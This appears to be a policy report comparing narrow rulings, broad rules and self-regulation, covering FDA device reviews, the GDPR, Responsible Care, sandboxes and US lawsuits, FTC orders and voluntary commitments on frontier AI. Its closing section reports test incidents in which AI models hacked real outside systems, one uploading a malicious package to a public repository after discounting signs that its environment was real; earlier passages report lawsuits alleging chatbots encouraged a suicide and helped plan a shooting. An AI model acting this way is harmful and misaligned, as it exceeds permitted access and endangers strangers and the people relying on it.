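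The first device of a type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the next company's device. Stern estimates that such a delay costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Delay is expensive partly because a patent runs from the day the company files it, as *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes, so time in review shortens the period of protected sales.

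Stern found that approval times for new devices had little to do with how novel the technology was. The FDA first approved implantable defibrillators in 1983, and from 1998 it put some modified versions in a new product category. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, these versions were delayed even though reviewers had years of experience with defibrillators. The delay arose because companies did not know what evidence to submit and the FDA did not know how to assess it.

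For nine types of medical device, the FDA later published guidance on what an application should contain and how it would judge one. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that approval times for later applicants then fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. If guidance on payment agents saved ten developers that much time each, their combined wait would be about five years shorter.

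Nine types of device is a small sample, and the FDA chose when to publish guidance. It probably did so once it understood a device, in which case reviews might have got faster anyway. The result therefore doesn't show that the FDA could have written good guidance before it saw the first applications, but it does suggest that an agency that has ruled on a few products should publish what it learned.

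Small companies seem to avoid going first. Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among the companies that followed them.

Stern, Kramer and colleagues (2017), in *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices*, found that high-risk heart devices with shorter reviews were more likely to have reports of adverse events. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that faster approval is always better for patients.

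### What happens when the rules ease

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class as evidence accumulates. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared device types that were moved down between 1980 and 2015 with similar types whose class did not change or changed later.

When the FDA moved devices from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and applications to the agency rose by 140% to 315% relative to the comparison groups. Smaller and less experienced firms accounted for the largest increases. Serious adverse events did not rise by a statistically significant amount. When the FDA moved devices from the middle class to the lowest, where companies mostly only register their factories, serious adverse events fell.

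Rogers attributes that surprising fall to legal liability. Companies with products in the middle class could often defend themselves in court by pointing out that they had complied with FDA requirements. In the lowest class they lost that defence, so they had more reason to make their products safe. The improvement came mainly from large firms, which cannot escape a big damages award by going bankrupt as easily as small ones can.

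This is some of the best evidence for Dickinson's view that ordinary liability can substitute for a regulator. But Rogers studied established products, such as soft contact lenses and ventilator tubing, whose faults doctors already knew. Rogers concludes that easing the rules can increase both innovation and risk when a technology is young and people are still discovering how it fails.

### Uncertainty and investment

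A company that doesn't know next year's rules may put off building a factory. To test this across the economy, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, counted articles in ten US newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and government policy. Students read 12,000 articles to check that the automated count was picking out the right ones.

Their index rose sharply between 2005–06 and 2011–12. In their statistical model, a rise of that size is followed by a fall of about 6% in investment. They also found that when uncertainty was high, firms that sell more to the government cut investment and hiring more than other firms.

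Those years include the financial crisis, which made governments unpredictable and would have cut investment even if governments had stayed predictable. Baker and colleagues accept that their results are "not necessarily causal".

Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, come closer to isolating the cause. They identified 146 events in US climate policy, such as decisions to join or leave the Paris Agreement, that had mainly political or climate-related origins. Because some events made policy stricter and others made it looser, they could separate the effect of uncertainty from that of strictness. A 50% rise in their uncertainty index, about its increase over the 2016–2020 election cycle, reduced private investment by close to 2% and output by 0.5%.

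Investment fell in some industries, but mining, oil and gas companies and utilities invested more, at least in the short term, perhaps to finish their projects before stricter rules arrived. If a regulator hints at a future cap on payment agents, developers could similarly rush to sign up customers before the cap takes effect. That would add to the path dependence the regulator was worried about.

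A broad rule gives companies certainty only if they expect it to last. In climate policy, much of the uncertainty came from broad measures that one administration adopted and the next reversed. Supporters of early rules sometimes cite this research as though adopting a broad rule would be enough to end the uncertainty.

*Measuring Cost of Regulation* (2026) studies the cost of regulation using transcripts of executives' earnings calls with investors, which reveal new compliance risks better than long-standing operating costs. In the working-paper version, *Measuring the Cost of Regulation*, firms more exposed to regulation grew more slowly and had lower profits, and the risk of violating a rule mattered more than the physical cost of complying with it. These effects were weaker for large firms. Executives may also talk about regulation more when business is bad, because it is convenient to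 blame.

### Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a very broad rule. It covers nearly every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the organisation is based.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. Many of the apps that left were probably no great loss. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because the number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages half of new apps also prevents many successful ones.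 The paper estimates that in the long run the law reduces the benefit users get from apps by 32%, not counting the value they place on privacy.

The study has no proper comparison group. The GDPR applies to any app with European users, so hardly any apps were clearly outside its reach. Kollnig and Binns, two Oxford computer scientists, argue in *Response* (2022) that the study probably overestimates how many apps the law drove out and that other changes in the Play Store may explain more of the exits. If Google had cleared out abandoned apps in the same months, for example, the data would look much the same.

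Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers and found some evidence of a real but smaller effect. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the damage.

Investors reacted too. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a study of 97,717 venture capital deals between 2014 and 2019. After May 2018, the number of EU deals led by US investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States. The fall was largest for companies that worked with data and companies raising money for the first time. EU investors did not cut back by a statistically significant amount, and the fall in US-led deals became smaller over time.

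This comparison can exaggerate the loss. If an investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the EU count falls by one and the US count rises by one, so the gap widens by two.

The law's benefits are harder to quantify. Apps became less intrusive after it took effect, though this was partly the continuation of an earlier trend. Janßen and colleagues also cite research showing that websites shared data with fewer outside companies, although some of that research found the reduction was temporary.

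Tomić and Dragičević (2026) defend the EU's record in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, using 4.7 million European patent applications. After the GDPR, patents in computer security and cryptography grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States. Among patents with applicants or inventors from several countries, which they treat as higher in quality, growth was 71% in the EU and 44% in the United States.

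They conclude that the law did not suppress innovation, but their evidence is too weak to support that. A privacy law creates demand for cryptography, so patents in that field could rise sharply even if app developers gave up. When they compared the EU with a weighted mix of the United States and Japan, the EU's share of privacy patents was 4.6 percentage points lower than expected, though a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. They also report that EU patents in core AI techniques grew faster than American ones around the time the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. But they have only one year of data after the proposal, and the Act did not become law until 2024.

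*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* found that companies with a deep presence in the EU and fast AI hiring had higher share returns around the announcement of that proposal. Investors apparently expected firms experienced with EU regulation to gain from the proposal. This fits Stigler's warning about established companies, but the study measures shareholders' guesses about a draft that changed a good deal before it became law.

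### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry offers an unusually clear test of self-regulation. In 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with their neighbours, but the programme had no means of punishing those that didn't.

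*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants report to the government. The sample covered 1,500 companies, and Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that he and King had allowed for differences in plant size and products. Members reduced their pollution no faster than non-members, and on some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

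*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses why self-regulation programmes attract heavy polluters and tempt members to make little effort. Heavy polluters gain the most from the respectability that membership brings. And because the public blames the whole industry for an accident, each company benefits when the others clean up, whether or not it does so itself.

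Companies chose whether to join, which limits what the comparison can prove. Members may have been slow to improve for reasons unrelated to the programme, such as older plants. The companies also reported their own emissions.

In later work published in 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants polluted more, by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. But their companion study found that Responsible Care had reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and attracts publicity, whereas emissions harm people outside it. The makers of payment agents likewise have good reasons of their own to stop errors that their customers notice, but much weaker ones to prevent harm to strangers.

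The prospect of regulation also affects what companies do voluntarily. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on AI companies and other firms that use AI, reports that staff often get funding for safety and fairness work by pointing to existing or expected regulation. They would lose that argument if a regulator convincingly promised never to regulate. However, spending does not guarantee results, and most AI companies' voluntary commitments, like the Responsible Care codes of the 1990s, carry no penalty for breaking them.

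### How slow is rulemaking?

The case against early rules relies heavily on the claim that US agencies cannot revise them quickly. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, tested the most easily measured part of this claim. They used data on every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006, including the years after McGarity's complaint, which were missing from their study of earlier decades. Agencies issued plenty of rules, fairly quickly. Extra procedural requirements seemed to speed rules up at first, but the effect faded and might reverse for proposals that had been pending a long time.

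The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study with similar results. Among 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules, the study found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply to the Yackees' work, argues that the better test is whether people who know an agency well think it can still do its job, and that very many of them think it can't. Experts who deal with agencies may remember the worst delays best, but they can also see how important each rule is and how long an agency works on a proposal before publishing it. A count of finished rules misses both, and gives a change to the duck-hunting season the same weight as a rule on airbags. In a 2009 study, the US Government Accountability Office followed 16 rules from start to finish and found that they took about four years on average, and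 in one case nearly 14.

Abandoned rules are missing too. When the car safety agency turned to recalls in the 1970s, it had fewer rules to be slow about.

For AI, it is more useful to know how fast agencies change existing rules, but there is much less data on this. In one discouraging example from Rogers, the FDA took nearly a decade to move daily-wear soft contact lenses to a less strict class, largely because it was relying on data that belonged to the manufacturers. An agency that secures its own access to test results when it writes a rule may find it easier to relax the rule later.

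### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a new product on real customers for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority created the first well-known one in 2015, according to Finextra's *Sandboxes help fintech startups raise money*. A company applies to join, agrees with the regulator on how many customers it may serve and how it will protect them, and reports the results. The regulator may give it a restricted licence, explain how existing rules apply to its product, or waive a rule that doesn't fit.

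Admitting a developer to a sandbox for payment agents would be a narrow decision. The developer might serve 500 firms for six months and promise to refund any wrong payment.

More than fifty countries have set up regulatory sandboxes. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to evaluate whether they help companies raise money. It was originally written for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. British firms entered the sandbox in successive groups, so the study could compare firms already in it with firms that had not yet entered. After entry, firms raised 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by 50% (for example, from 10% to 15%). They were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

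Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox helped by reducing regulatory costs and by giving investors more information about the firms. But the regulator chooses which firms to admit, so some of them might have done well anyway, and investors may take admission as an official endorsement that the regulator never meant to give.

The study also measures success from the companies' point of view. It doesn't test whether customers were safer or whether the regulator wrote better rules afterwards. Whether the rules improved matters most to someone deciding whether to postpone a broad rule. A sandbox that helps companies raise money but produces no published lessons does little more for the regulator than simply waiting would.

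### Choosing between narrow and broad decisions

None of these studies compares narrow rulings with a broad rule for the same product. The devices in Stern's study already went through individual approval, so the study measures the delay under a narrow system and how much general guidance helps. The app and investment studies compare a broad law with the weaker one it replaced. Comparing the 7.2-month delay with the loss of a third of all apps therefore can't show which approach is better.

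Together, these studies suggest an order in which an agency could act. The FDA ruled on individual devices, published guidance on how to test them, and in some cases relaxed the requirements for a whole type of device once its faults were well known. For payment agents, an agency could start by telling every developer how to run an invoice trial and which errors to report, while still deciding product by product who may sell. That would remove much of the guesswork without setting a permanent limit on what the agents may do. The Responsible Care results give the agency good reason to check the reports itself and penalise false ones.

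Small firms do badly when standards are unclear, because they avoid going first, and when a broad rule arrives, because they struggle to pay for compliance. These findings probably apply to start-ups that sell payment agents. They are less relevant to the few companies that build frontier AI, which can afford lawyers and are unlikely to abandon a model because of a seven-month review.

These studies measure months of delay, money raised, tons of pollution and injuries to individual patients, which are common enough to show up in a few years of data. The biggest difficulty in applying the studies to AI is that catastrophes are too rare to show up in so little data.

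Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology has a 1-in-200 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost 1,000 units. A rule that costs 3 units a year would prevent it. The rule is worth having because it avoids an average of 5 units of damage a year. Now suppose a researcher compares twenty years in a country with the rule and twenty years in a country without it. There is about a 90% chance that no disaster happens in either country, in which case the researcher would correctly report that the rule cost 60 units and had no measurable benefit.

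## Frontier AI in the United States since 2023: lawsuits, enforcement and company promises

Congress has passed no general law on AI. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people suing AI companies have mostly had to use older laws, and federal officials have relied heavily on the companies' promises. The United States is therefore the closest thing to a test of narrow decisions and self-regulation applied to frontier AI itself. The test is imperfect because several states have passed AI laws, and because we can't observe what would have happened over the same four years under a federal statute. The US record can still be used to measure how many questions this approach answers, and how quickly.

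### Three years of *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, accusing them of copying its articles to train their models. The main question is whether such copying is fair use, the defence Google won with against Oracle. *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (Allyn, 2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein narrowed the claims fifteen months later but let the suit proceed. In September 2026 both sides asked him to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November but had not yet ruled. If he wants a trial, it could take place in 2027, according to *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (Axios, 2026), and the losing side would probably appeal.

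Much of the delay came from disputes over evidence. In one, the Times sought records of users' ChatGPT conversations to show how people used its articles. OpenAI, the defendant, says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations and that OpenAI eventually had to hand over 20 million, after removing or masking personal details. The users had no part in the lawsuit, but minimalists are supposed to count burdens on outsiders too.

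The Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (*Lawfare*, 2026) that the delay may also affect how courts rule. When he wrote, the case had more than 1,300 docket entries. In the first months of 2026 it went from entry 1,082, a letter about Copilot logs, to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition. Over roughly the same period, the annualised revenue of Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, grew from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. Fair use gives judges plenty of discretion, and Wilf-Townsend thinks few will use it to wreck an industry of that size. He hopes the developers win on fair use, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate how much delay has helped them.

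Lawyers now make this argument directly to judges. In a fair use appeal described below, Ross Intelligence told the court that the government "heavily relies on AI models", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). In September, the federal government filed a brief supporting OpenAI, which warned that misunderstanding fair use would hinder "American prosperity and economic mobility" (United States, 2026). Neither argument would have been as persuasive in early 2024. Callander worries that a growing industry wins over legislators, and in these cases growth also gives the industry an argument to use in court.

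No judge has admitted to being swayed by this, however, and Ross lost anyway.

### The fair use rulings so far

Ross built a search engine for lawyers. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued it in May 2020 for training the search engine on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. Ross shut down in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross four years later but kept his decision narrow. Because the field was changing rapidly, he added that "only non-generative AI is before me today", as quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

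The Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026, according to *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) by Authors Alliance, a group that thinks the judges got the law wrong. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first US appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Ross had sold a direct competitor to Westlaw, so the makers of general-purpose chatbots can still argue that they are different.

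In June 2025, two California judges ruled on whether training generative AI on copyrighted books was fair use. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors suing it had argued their case badly (a table in Contreras 2026 summarises the outcome as fair use "due to poor lawyering"), but he wrote that training without permission would usually be illegal.

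OpenAI cites both rulings as confirmation that training is fair use. It is right about who won, but it leaves out most of what Chhabria wrote. Everyone who interprets these narrow rulings has a strong reason to read them in their own favour.

While the question remains open, companies are dealing with it through private agreements. OpenAI reports that more than 20 publications had partnered with it by 2024, and Axios discloses that it is one of them. A publisher that can't afford to sue has to negotiate without knowing whether it owns the right it is selling.

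The number of copyright suits against AI companies has grown much faster than the number of fair use rulings. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) mapped 138 suits by 29 August 2026, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight more in November alone. Contreras's table lists three fair use rulings, only one of which an appeals court has reviewed.

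### Chatbots that harm people

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and Garcia said the chatbot had encouraged him.

The company asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing in part that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 she declined to rule that they were, at least at that stage, and let most of the claims proceed. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product, which eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* calls the basis for product liability claims. That matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design, whereas a publisher usually isn't liable for dangerous ideas.

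The case ended before anyone could test that ruling at trial or on appeal. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The filings disclosed no terms and no admission of liability, Fortune (2026) reported. A settlement was probably the best outcome for a grieving family, but it gave other developers no guidance on what makes a chatbot safe.

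Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. Bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against the company that files, and its creditors must share the proceeds of the sale. Buyers at such auctions usually take the business free of earlier claims, so the chatbots may well remain available after the company that was answerable for them is gone.

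The families who had already sued Character.AI at least had a second defendant that could pay, Google. According to eWEEK, Google paid $2.7 billion in the licensing deal that brought back Character.AI's founders. Someone harmed by a start-up without a rich partner would have nobody else to sue. Ross and Character.AI failed for different reasons, but both ran out of money before the courts had settled the law.

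Other suits are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A widow is suing the company over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI answers that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The two sides are also arguing about free speech (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*), an issue the judge in Garcia's case left open in 2025.

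State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, but because they filed separately, eight courts could reach different decisions. Florida sued first, in June, and by September the courts had decided only where the case should be heard. A federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

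Suits like these can lead to something close to a general rule without a vote by any legislature. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that a settlement with Meta in August over teenagers and social media encouraged the attorneys general. If OpenAI settled on similar terms, it might well change ChatGPT for everyone, and its rivals would study the settlement as privacy lawyers once studied the FTC's.

### The Rytr order

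The FTC has used its old power over deceptive business practices against several AI companies, including DoNotPay and Workado. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one. Workado claimed 98% accuracy for a detector of AI-written text that scored 53% in testing. These orders are narrow, and they are also shallow because they rest on a principle few people dispute, that companies should not invent accuracy figures.

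Rytr sold an AI writing assistant whose many uses included generating customer reviews. A user could type a few words and get a detailed review with particulars the user had never supplied. The FTC alleged in September 2024 that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. It didn't identify any that had been posted to deceive a customer, but it argued that the review feature had hardly any use except deception. The commissioners voted three to two to approve an order that barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews.

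One of the two dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, thought it wrong to treat a tool as illegal because somebody might use it for fraud. He became chairman in January 2025. That July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review earlier orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the agency set the Rytr order aside, concluding that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law.

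A minimalist could be pleased with this outcome. If the order was a mistake, it burdened one small company for about a year, and the agency undid it without a new statute or a long rulemaking. By comparison, California took 38 years over sofa foam. But nobody learned anything about fake reviews in the meantime. The commission reversed the order because its membership had changed, and no court ruled on whether a company may sell a tool that is mostly useful for deception. Another developer planning a similar product in 2026 has little to go on beyond the current chairman's views.

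In September 2025 the FTC also took a preparatory step, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The inquiry gives the agency information it would otherwise have to get through a lawsuit.

### What has been decided

*America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (Jamison and Chelle, 2026) credits judges with defining responsible AI use one case at a time, and gives two further examples. In the first, *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected the host's defamation claim, citing OpenAI's disclaimers and the absence of malice. The journalist hadn't believed the chatbot either, so the ruling offers limited guidance for cases where someone believes a false output. In the second, the tutoring company iTutorGroup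 paid to settle a federal age discrimination case in 2023. Its software automatically rejected women of 55 or over and men of 60 or over, a rule that software can apply without AI.

| Question | Decided by early December 2026 | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Is training on copyrighted work fair use? | No, for one competing search tool (appeals court); yes, for two chatbot developers (trial judges, with conflicting reasons) | Generative AI on appeal |
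| Is a chatbot a product? | One trial judge let the claim proceed | Which designs are defective |
| Is a chatbot's output protected speech? | One trial judge declined to say so at an early stage | Nearly all of it |
| Is a developer liable for false statements about people? | Not in one Georgia case | A falsehood that someone believes |
| Can selling a tool be illegal because users may deceive others with it? | The FTC said yes, then withdrew the order | All of it |

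A larger gap in the list is that none of these disputes concerns whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, or what a developer must do to keep control of it. People sue over harm that has already happened to them, which is the selection problem Solow-Niederman describes.

Some critics of regulation also doubt that lawsuits can take its place. The free-market think tank R Street argues in *America’s Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* that litigation sends "fragmentary, delayed signals" and that settlements hide useful information. It prefers common testing standards, incident reporting and sandboxes, with courts enforcing standards that already exist. Wilf-Townsend, who is much friendlier to agencies, also wants clear rules or safe harbours so that private lawsuits don't have to establish the basics. R Street's position is awkward for Dickinson, who shares its distrust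 of ambitious regulators but would rely on the common law, which R Street thinks will drive small developers out of the market.

Wilf-Townsend points out that delay does not always help AI companies. A hospital that can't tell whether it would be liable for an AI tool's mistakes may sensibly decide not to use the tool. Unsettled law seems to favour whatever people are already doing, so it helps companies that have begun training models and hinders those that have not yet entered medicine.

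### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The commitments included having outsiders test models for dangers before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations covered largely the same issues, which has not happened at the federal level.

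In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues broke each commitment into specific actions and gave 16 companies credit for what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may have had excellent security for its weights and published nothing about it, and some secrecy about security is reasonable. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. But it does show that two years after companies made these promises at the White House, outsiders often could not tell whether they had kept them. With Responsible Care, researchers could at least check chemical companies' promises against their reported emissions.

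Several developers have also published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model gains dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. These frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments, and developers have acted on them. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help with such weapons.

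The companies can also rewrite their promises. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to allow weaker safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its original policy, which was to stop training more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It now promises to publish regular reports on risk and to delay development in narrower circumstances.

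There is a serious argument for both changes. If a careful developer stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one ends up with the most powerful model, and the pause has made nobody safer. But every company can make the same argument, so voluntary promises can't solve the problem. The promises are also weakest when competition is most intense. And the FTC's power to punish broken promises gives companies a reason to make vague ones, as it does with privacy policies.

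### Testing by agreement, and the September accord

The federal government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began in 2024, under an earlier name, with agreements giving it access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute writes in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that by May 2026 it had agreements with most frontier companies. He describes the center as an "early alert system" that provides some independent check on companies' claims.

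Londono was writing because new models that could find and exploit weaknesses in software had frightened officials. Some wanted the White House to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", which he called an overcorrection. He asked whether a government that reacts this way to every advance has a policy at all. But testing models is worthwhile only if officials are willing to change course in response to what they learn, as under Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit.

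The center can test a model and publish what it finds, but it can't keep the model off the market. A company that dislikes the results can decline to renew the agreement.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leading companies signed another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported in early December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

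Outside auditors would address the main weakness Wang and colleagues found, if they publish enough for others to judge. Oddly, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and a company that pays its own auditor will probably prefer an accommodating one. As of 5 December neither deadline had passed, so it is too early to know how the companies will respond. Three years after the first White House commitments, the government has asked for better evidence but still has no penalty for companies that withhold it.

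### Lobbying and the states

The industry has become a political force, much as Callander would expect. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new political group, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million to spend on elections. The group opposes what it regards as excessive regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill.

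Callander hoped that competing firms would lobby against one another, and to some extent they do. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. That October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating, and safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said that this wording was imprecise and that it would rewrite it.

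The AI industry's most persistent federal aim has been to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them. The Senate removed the ban by 99 to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the laws stayed in force unless a court or a legislature changed them.

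The Senate vote is good evidence that the industry does not always get what it wants. It is also a reminder of how much depends on the states. If Congress blocked state laws without passing its own, it would repeat what the FCC did with Vonage, on a far larger scale.

### How fast each side moves

Months are a crude way to compare courts with AI developers, but the differences are large.

| Interval | Months |
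|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | about 2 |
| Garcia's suit to the first important ruling | 7 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | about 13 |
| The Times's suit to the first important ruling | 15 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 |
| The Times's suit to a ruling on fair use | more than 35 |
| An average federal rule in the 2009 government study | about 48 |
| Thomson Reuters's suit against Ross to the appeal ruling | 77 |

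Companies choose their own version numbers, and OpenAI released several important models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a benchmark shows progress better than version numbers do. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The increase took 14 months, one month less than the Times had waited to learn whether its case could go ahead. A regulator's mid-2025 view of AI's abilities would have been badly out of date by autumn 2026, although mathematical ability isn't a measure of danger.

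The mismatch matters less for questions that change little from one model to the next. Whether a company may copy a newspaper to train a model is much the same question for GPT-4 as for GPT-6.2, so a ruling in 2027 will still be useful. But a finding about what a particular model can do, or whether a particular safeguard works, may be obsolete before the court rules. Deciding case by case therefore works better for settling the parties' obligations to each other than for determining whether the latest model is safe.

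Courts can also move faster than the table suggests. When the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, the company asked for emergency relief from an immediate injury, and a judge quickly blocked the label. Wilf-Townsend contrasts that speed with the pace of the copyright cases, and thinks judges could also speed up ordinary AI cases by accepting less evidence. A general rule would not necessarily arrive sooner than a court ruling.

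### Are the safety questions squarely presented?

A minimalist would leave the broad questions about dangerous AI undecided until a concrete incident forced someone to answer them, and concrete incidents did occur in 2026.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have downloaded it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN reported in August that a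 Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and in September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

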